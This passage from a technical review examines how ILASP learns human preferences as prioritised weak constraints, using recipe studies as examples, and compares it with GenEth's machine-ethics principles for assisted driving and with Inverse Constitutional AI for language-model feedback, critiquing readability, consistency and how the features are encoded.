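| 15 components | 72.1% | 42.2% | 38.2% | 40 s | 1.9 |
| 20 components | 72.4% | 42.8% | 37.8% | 59 s | 2.0 |

The lists built from recognisable features predicted the held-back labels best. Their accuracy of 77.5% is about five points below the neural networks' average of 82.72%, a small loss in accuracy for a list of five readable lines. The real gap is probably larger, because the ILASP tests used the ten people with the best networks, and those networks must have done at least as well as the average. If ILASP's accuracy also counted true negatives and the networks' did not, the gap would widen to about 17 points.

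The 53 test pairs came from the same 21 recipes as the training pairs, and many of them followed from the training pairs by transitivity. This table therefore doesn't show how well a list would predict the person's judgment of a recipe they had not sorted. No version of the recipe experiment held back all the pairs involving one recipe, as the harder car test did with cars.

The 43 hours are surprising, because in the journey experiments ILASP3 handled 200 pairs with 20% wrong labels in about a minute. Fossemò and colleagues think the people's preferences were more complex than the networks' imitations of them, since ILASP needed less than two hours for 190 network-labelled pairs with the same 15 features. The ties probably added time, because an `=` that the person never meant rules out most lists that express a real preference, and the search has to weigh each such loss against the others.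 The lists in the recipe study were also longer, with five constraints compared with at most three in the journey experiments.

The lists based on components took less than a minute, but each constraint refers to a mixture of many features. Fossemò and colleagues translate a component back into the few original features with the largest weights in it. This drops the other features, which also contributed to the ranking, so the list a person reads is not exactly the one ILASP tested.

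### Comparison with stated tastes

The survey also asked people directly how much they like each ingredient and cooking method on a scale from 1 to 10. Fossemò and colleagues used these ratings to check whether a learned list points in the same direction as the person's stated tastes. For every feature in the list, they built a new constraint from the rating alone and then compared how the two lists rank pairs of recipes. Their formula turns the ratings into the following constraints:

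| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward | Reward |
| Priority level | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose ILASP learns a single constraint that penalises browning. If the person rated browning 3, the formula also produces a penalty, and the two lists agree on every pair. If the person rated it 7, the formula produces a reward, and the lists disagree whenever one recipe involves more browning than the other.

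The lists learned from people's own pairs agreed with their stated tastes on 60% of pairs when ILASP used the 15 features, and on 54 to 63% when it used components. For the global lists that imitated networks, agreement was 58 to 71% with the original features and 50 to 64% with components. None of these figures is high, but the reference lists built from people's ratings are questionable too. A rating measures only how much someone likes an ingredient, but the formula uses it to set strict priorities among ingredients. Someone who rates meat 1 and dairy 9 gets a penalty for meat at level 4 and a reward for dairy at level 5. The reference list then ranks a meat dish with a little more cheese above a meatless dish with less, which a vegetarian would reject. The formula also assigns a rating of 10 to level 6, although Fossemò and colleagues intended the levels to run from 1 to 5.

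The comparison also includes only the features that ILASP chose, so it does not penalize a list that ignores the person's strongest dislike. A stricter check would build one reference list from all the ratings and let people state which ingredients matter most to them.

### Student groups, 2025

*Beyond ChatGMP* (2025) applies ILASP to the answers of a language model used in teaching. Users often don't state their preferences, such as the tone or length of a reply, in their prompts. The study used ILASP to learn the preferences of groups of students who took part in an interview exercise, and used these to tailor the model's responses. As a proof of concept, it shows that the steps can be connected, but not how much the answers improve.

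In this design a learned preference goes into the model's prompt, whereas a solver would apply it as a weak constraint and follow the priorities strictly. A language model prompted with "keep it short, and if possible friendly" may still write a long, friendly reply. Enforcing the ranking would require generating several replies, describing each by its length and tone, and using the weak constraints to select the best. Learning one list for a group also raises the problems with pooled judgments described in the previous section.

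### Untested questions

The car, sushi and recipe tests on real people measured how well ILASP's lists predict preferences. They did not check whether people hold the strict priorities that the lists express, and a list can predict well even if people don't hold them. A direct check would be to run ILASP twice on the same answers, once with several priority levels and once with a single level and a range of weights, and compare the predictions. The recipe study comes close with its runs from `#maxp(1)` to `#maxp(5)`, but if that setting also capped the number of constraints, the gain in fidelity could come from the extra constraints alone. It would be better to ask each person about the pairs on which the two lists disagree.

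How many judgments a real person has to make is also unknown. The figure of about ten comes from simulated academics. The car and sushi tests used around 40 judgments on ten items, and the recipe test used 157 on 21 recipes, which is most of the possible pairs in each case. Nobody gradually reduced the number to see when the predictions become unreliable. The people also judged fixed sets of items, so the tests don't measure how much time users could save by choosing informative pairs.

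Finally, each person answered once. If the same people had judged the same cars a month later, some of their answers would probably have changed, and the share that stayed the same would indicate how accurate any list could be. One could also learn a list from each session and compare the two. If they predicted equally well but put different criteria at the top, that would be a reason not to read either as the person's priorities.

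## Whether people can read and correct the result, and the case of moral judgments

People may be able to read a short list of weak constraints and still misjudge which of two options it ranks higher. They may also understand the list perfectly while the system it describes behaves differently. "Transparent" can therefore refer to readability, correct understanding or control over the system, and each needs separate evidence.

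### Reading a learned list

Fossemò and colleagues give an example of a typical list that ILASP learns when it imitates a neural network trained on one person's recipe judgments. It has five weak constraints, each on its own level. The most important one is:

```
:~ value(dairies, V1), category(3). [V1@5, V1]
```

V1 is the amount of dairy in a recipe, and category 3 stands for first courses, such as pasta. The other four constraints have the same form but apply to every course, and a minus sign before V1 turns the penalty into a reward. From the highest level down, the list means:

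| Level | Feature | Weight | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Dairy, in first courses only | V1 | A first course should contain as little dairy as possible. |
| 4 | Stewing | V1 | A recipe should involve as little stewing as possible. |
| 3 | Difficulty | −V1 | A harder recipe is better than an easier one. |
| 2 | Meat | −V1 | More meat is better. |
| 1 | Vegetables | −V1 | More vegetables are better. |

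Each line matters only when two recipes tie on every line above it. Four invented dishes, listed from best to worst, show the effect:

| Dish | Dairy content | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese soufflé (starter) | 5 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meatballs (second course) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Beef stew (second course) | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
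| Vegetable lasagne (first course) | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

The soufflé contains the most dairy and still ranks first, because the dairy penalty applies only to first courses. Someone who dislikes dairy in any dish can find the condition that causes this, `category(3)`, and delete it. The costs at level 5 then become 5, 2, 0 and 3, so the stew ranks first, followed by the meatballs, the lasagne and the soufflé. It would be hard to make such a precise correction by changing a number inside a neural network.

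Even a small edit can reorder many pairs, including some the user has already judged. After changing a line, the user should test the new list against all the original judgments and look at any it no longer reproduces. The user can also move the corrected line into the background knowledge and have ILASP relearn the other lines.

### How readers go wrong

Fossemò and colleagues summarise their list by saying that vegetables, meat and difficulty tend to make a recipe more attractive, at different priority levels, while stewing and dairy in first courses count against it. The summary describes the direction of every line correctly, but a reader might expect the lasagne to do well, since it has the most vegetables and is as difficult as the soufflé. It ranks last because its dairy outweighs everything else. The summary also leaves out that the dairy line ranks a first course with any dairy below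 every starter and second course, however unappealing those are on the other lines.

The level numbers cause a worse misreading. One passage of the same paper wrongly describes level 1 as minimised first. A reader who followed it would start with vegetables and rank the lasagne first, then the stew, the meatballs and the soufflé, which is the reverse of the correct order. In one of the paper's worked examples, the person prefers the second recipe, but the pair's label means the first is better. Specialists can confuse these directions, so a lay reader needs the priorities written out in order, with the most important at the top.

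Lists built from principal components are harder to read, because the translation back into recipe features keeps only those with unusually large weights in a component (more than two standard deviations above the average, ignoring signs). Suppose ILASP penalises a component made up of 0.6 × pasta − 0.6 × meat + 0.3 × eggs + 0.3 × dairy + 0.3 × frying, and the translation keeps only pasta and meat:

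| Dish | Pasta | Meat | Eggs | Dairy | Frying | Penalty on the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pasta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Fried pasta cake | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |

A reader who sees "less pasta, more meat" would conclude that the pasta cake ranks higher, because it contains less pasta. But the constraint ILASP learned ranks the plain pasta higher.

It is an open question whether lay readers avoid such mistakes. Fossemò and colleagues argue that even non-experts can understand weak constraints because they translate easily into natural language, though they add that the translation can take some effort. They measure a list's complexity by counting its constraints, which doesn't test whether people understand them. In future work, they want to translate the lists with a parser or a language model and then have lay users assess how accurate and understandable they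 are. The translations would need checking too, since strict priorities are easily lost, as they were in the researchers' own summary.

To test whether people can read a list, researchers could show them the list and pairs of new recipes, and ask which recipe in each pair the list ranks higher. The solver supplies the correct answers. Asking only whether the list seems clear would not be enough, because someone who reads the levels in the wrong order may still find it clear. Researchers could also plant an error in a list and ask people to find and repair it.

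Readers also differ in what they find helpful. In *PREF-XAI*, Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing explanations to suit the reader. It collects all the if-then rules that fit one prediction of a black-box model and has the reader rank a few of them. From that ranking, it infers how much the reader cares about each feature, how well the data support a rule, and the rule's length. It then uses these preferences to rank the remaining rules.

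ILASP measures length the same way for everyone. When several lists tie for the lowest score, the reader could pick the one that is easiest to follow, but it might not be the one that matches the person's priorities.

### Explaining a system and controlling it

Editing a list that imitates a neural network doesn't change the network. If a reader deletes `category(3)` from the list, the network still ranks recipes as before. To change its rankings, someone would have to retrain it, for example on pairs labelled by the corrected list, and then check whether the rankings had changed as intended. Fossemò and colleagues present their method only as a way to explain a finished network, not to improve or correct it.

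The list agrees with the network on only some pairs, so a line that a reader objects to may not reflect how the network judges. The list may also miss a tendency that the network has. A line that suggests prejudice is a good reason to test the network on pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, but it doesn't prove that the network is prejudiced.

If a solver uses the list to choose, the list determines the choice. An academic who lets clingo pick a timetable by the learned constraints can trace the result to the highest priority level at which it beat the alternatives, and any edit to the constraints applies from the next choice. Errors in the facts can still lead to bad choices, so if someone records the wrong amount of dairy in a recipe, the solver can apply the list correctly and recommend the wrong dish. The user also loses some accuracy, because the lists predicted people's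 answers less well than the networks did.

### GenEth: principles from ethicists' judgments

The difference between explaining and controlling matters most when the judgments are moral. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, have long argued that explicit principles should guide the behaviour of autonomous machines, and that ethicists should supply the judgments. A survey, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020), covers three of their systems. MedEthEx advises on biomedical dilemmas, EthEl decides how to remind a patient to take medication, and GenEth can handle any domain. All three use inductive logic programming to learn from judged pairs when one action is ethically preferable to another, much as ILASP learns from its ordering examples.

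Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate their method with a car that can take over from its driver. An ethicist describes each action by integers that measure how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, such as respecting the driver's autonomy. A case is the better action's values minus the worse action's values. Their six cases are:

| Situation | Better action | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Preventing harm |
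|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane, road clear | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 4. Driver brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
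| 5. Driver speeds greatly for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth learns a principle that consists of alternatives. Each alternative sets lower bounds on the differences Δd between two actions, and an action is preferable if it meets all the bounds in at least one alternative:

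p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)

GenEth starts with every bound at its minimum, so each action counts as preferable to every other. It reverses the signs in each case to get a negative case, which the principle must not cover. It then raises the bounds until they exclude all the negative cases. If this also excludes a positive case, GenEth adds another alternative to cover that case.

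For case 1, a single bound suffices: the better action may be at most 1 point worse on autonomy. Case 2 violates this bound, because taking control loses 2 points on autonomy. GenEth therefore adds an alternative under which an action is also preferable if it is at least 1 point better at staying in the lane. From all six cases, it learns that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

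- It is at least 1 point better at staying in the lane.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point better on the speed limit and at most 1 point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most 1 point worse on each of lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm.

Anderson and Anderson paraphrase this in plain English. Staying in the lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. The paraphrase sounds sensible, but the condition on staying in the lane has no exceptions. Suppose a driver is about to hit a person and the next lane is free. The values below stay within the ranges GenEth uses after case 4, and the actions tie on collisions and speed:

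| Action | Lane | Autonomy | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave control with the driver | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Brake hard in the lane | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Steer into the next lane | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Under this principle, steering is preferable to leaving control because it prevents more harm, and leaving control is preferable to steering because the car stays in its lane. GenEth treats two actions as equally good if each is preferable to the other, so leaving control, which hits the person, ties with steering, which avoids them. Braking ties with steering for the same reasons, but it is better than leaving control. Since steering ties with two actions that are not equally good, the principle does not define the transitive relation that Anderson and Anderson want so that a system can sort its possible actions.

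The GenEth paper acknowledges that six cases are few and predicts that more will refine the principle. If an ethicist judged steering to be better than leaving control with the driver, GenEth would have to add a bound to the condition on staying in the lane. Readers can see that this bound is missing if they read the five conditions literally, but not if they read only the paraphrase.

Weak constraints give each action its own costs, so they can't produce such inconsistent ties. One list that reproduces all six cases is:

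```
:~ prevents_harm(D). [-D@3, 1, D]
:~ stays_in_lane(D). [-D@2, 2, D]
:~ keeps_speed_limit(D). [-D@2, 3, D]
:~ respects_autonomy(D). [-D@1, 4, D]
```

The learned list ranks steering first, then braking, then leaving control. However, the six cases don't establish that preventing harm comes first, because none of them sets harm against staying in the lane. An equally short list that puts staying in the lane first also fits the cases, and it would rank steering last. Collisions are missing from the list because the number of collisions differs only in case 4, where the difference in harm already settles the ranking. An ethicist reading the list would probably object to both problems and could then supply the missing cases.

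Linear weights on duties are enough for these six cases, but Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that they cannot capture all the relations between duties. Where weights are not enough, ILASP's priority levels would not help either, because when degrees have a limited range, priority levels rank actions exactly as large weights do. ILASP would need constraints with further conditions, such as a penalty that applies only when harm passes a threshold.

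### The test against ethicists

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson compared its choices with those of five ethicists. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The paper mentions 28 questions in each domain, but its totals fit 28 questions altogether, or 140 answers. Of these answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's, and a majority of the ethicists agreed with it on every question.

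One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were cases GenEth had learned from, so much of the agreement shows only that the other ethicists shared the original judgments. The test did not measure whether the ethicists accepted the principles themselves, such as the unconditional rule about staying in the lane.

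Anderson and Anderson suggest that rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer would improve the result. This might remove misunderstandings, but it would also steer the ethicists towards the features that GenEth already uses, so the test would be less likely to reveal a missing feature.

The most disputed domain was treatment refusal, where a health worker must decide whether to try again to change a patient's mind. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They give the same answer to critics who hold that all moral judgments are relative to a person or society. They claim there is agreement on many particular cases, and would limit machines to those.

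GenEth's principles are meant to control behaviour. The Andersons' project website, Machine Ethics, describes a deployment step in which a system uses a principle to determine and defend its actions. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a later use, in which a principle is used to evaluate actions continually by features such as honouring commitments, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. GenEth can justify a choice by stating how two options compared on each feature and citing the principle.

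An ethicist who objects to a choice can also trace each alternative in the principle to the cases that produced it and see which judgments to reconsider. ILASP users can get similar information by deleting one constraint from a list and checking which judgments the remaining constraints no longer reproduce.

### Ethical rules as answer set programs

*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2021) describes a system that learns ethical rules for customer service in a language closer to ILASP's. A company's code of ethics may require honesty or confidentiality, but these words are too abstract to decide whether a particular answer to a customer is acceptable. The system starts with an answer set program containing the parts of the code that give a clear decision procedure. It then uses inductive logic programming to learn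 the missing detailed rules from interactions with customers.

A rule of this kind could look as follows:

```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claims_benefit(A), not evidence(A).
```

The rule classes an answer as unethical if it claims a benefit for a product and nothing in the program supports the claim. A manager can read the rule, object that some obvious claims need no evidence, and add an exception. But the rule does not rank two unethical answers. If every available answer had some fault and a company wanted the least bad one, it would need weak constraints, and judged pairs to learn them from.

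### Principles written in plain language

All these systems need someone to define the features first. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the criteria. Constitutional AI trains a language model on feedback that follows a written list of principles, the "constitution". Inverse Constitutional AI starts from the feedback, which consists of pairs of texts with the better one marked, and looks for a list of at most n principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the choices as possible. ILASP instead weighs the length of a list against the choices it fails to reproduce.

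The method has these main steps:

1. A language model sees a pair of texts with the preferred one marked and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. For every pair, a language model decides which text each principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
4. The method drops principles that do more harm than good or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the others by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

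A language model given the final list then judges new pairs. A principle's position on the list reflects how many choices it helped to reproduce, but a reader could easily mistake the order for a ranking by priority.

The method can draw on a much larger vocabulary than ILASP. Findeis and colleagues generated test data from odd rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. From only 30 pairs, the method often found principles close to those rules. An ILASP user would have had to include cats and ice cream in the mode bias beforehand and describe every text in those terms. People can also edit the principles without learning a formal language.

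Such a list has a less exact meaning. Findeis and colleagues call it a "lossy", non-unique compression of the data, and note that the model has to interpret principles that may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. In one experiment, they reversed all the human choices in a data set and learned principles from the reversed pairs. With these principles, GPT-4o agreed with 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, compared with 27% without them. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the text had much less effect on its choices than on GPT-4o's.

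Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, examined this gap more closely. They argue that a flat list of principles isn't yet a decision rule, because it leaves open how to combine them. Suppose text A is more accurate, and text B is more concise and more polite. If each principle has one vote, B wins. If accuracy has priority, A wins. Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in different ways and compared the results on pairs that the method hadn't learned from:

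| How the choice is made | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote of the principles | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate relevant principle decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs. Agreement rose to 78% with the refined principles, which came from a procedure that discards weak candidates early and rewrites middling ones using examples where they succeed and fail. Part of the language model's advantage thus probably came from its own preferences, which aren't in the list of principles.

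Different models also apply the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured about 73% of the time. One model, when asked twice, gave the same answer 81% of the time. The six models in the study included GPT-4o and small versions of GPT-5.4, and stronger models may be more consistent. By contrast, a solver given the same weak constraints and facts always produces the same costs.

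Weak constraints could supply the missing rule for combining principles. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to represent a majority vote among d principles, where d is odd. With 29 principles, that is 16,384. A rule that consults the principles in order of priority needs only 2d + 1, or 59. Weak constraints need one line per principle for either rule, with all the lines on one level for a majority vote and each on its own level for strict priority. They can also mix the two:

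```
:~ favoured(accurate). [-1@2, 1]
:~ favoured(concise). [-1@1, 2]
:~ favoured(polite). [-1@1, 3]
```

A language model could propose the principles and decide which text each one favours, and ILASP could learn their weights and levels from the human choices. Readers could then see how the list settles every conflict between accuracy and politeness, but they would still depend on the language model to decide which text is more polite. Since `favoured` describes one text relative to another, the list would no longer guarantee a consistent ranking of three or more texts.

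### Who encodes the morally relevant features

Critics can object that the difficult moral judgments are made before learning starts, when someone describes the actions. In GenEth's case 4, a vehicle may ram the car from behind, and the encoding gives not taking control a value of −2 for preventing harm. In case 6, the car is about to hit a person, and not taking control gets −1. By these numbers, being rammed is the greater harm. The judgments were still right, because taking control was better in both cases. But a system that had to choose between the two harms would follow the numbers, and someone who read only the principle would not see them.

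Anderson and Anderson reply that the encoding can develop along with the principle. GenEth starts with no features, gets them from the ethicist case by case, and checks for contradictions. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite judgments, and both judgments are correct, the descriptions must have left something out. The ethicist then has to name a new feature or allow finer degrees of an old one. For example, if speed were the only feature, the trip to hospital and the reckless drive could have the same description until the ethicist added the prevention of harm.

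This safeguard reveals a missing feature only if the ethicist gives opposite judgments on two cases with the same description. Until then, another feature may fit the judgments in its place. The safeguard also can't detect a wrong number, such as the −1 for hitting a person, unless the number leads to a contradiction. GenEth's interface suggests what type of case might refine the principle next, but someone still has to think of the case.

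Another reply is that people can at least argue about an explicit encoding. Anderson and Anderson claim that when ethicists disagree, GenEth shows whether they see different features, different degrees of the same features, or different weights. Inverse Constitutional AI avoids the manual encoding, but it uses a language model to judge what counts as polite or harmful separately for each pair, and these judgments can change between runs.

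The objection thus applies to every method here, so a person who wants to correct moral priorities should have the encoded cases as well as the learned list. Several ethicists could encode the same cases independently, and ILASP could learn a list from each version. If the lists put different duties at the top, the priorities depend on the encoding, and the ethicists should agree on how to describe the cases before anyone relies on a list.
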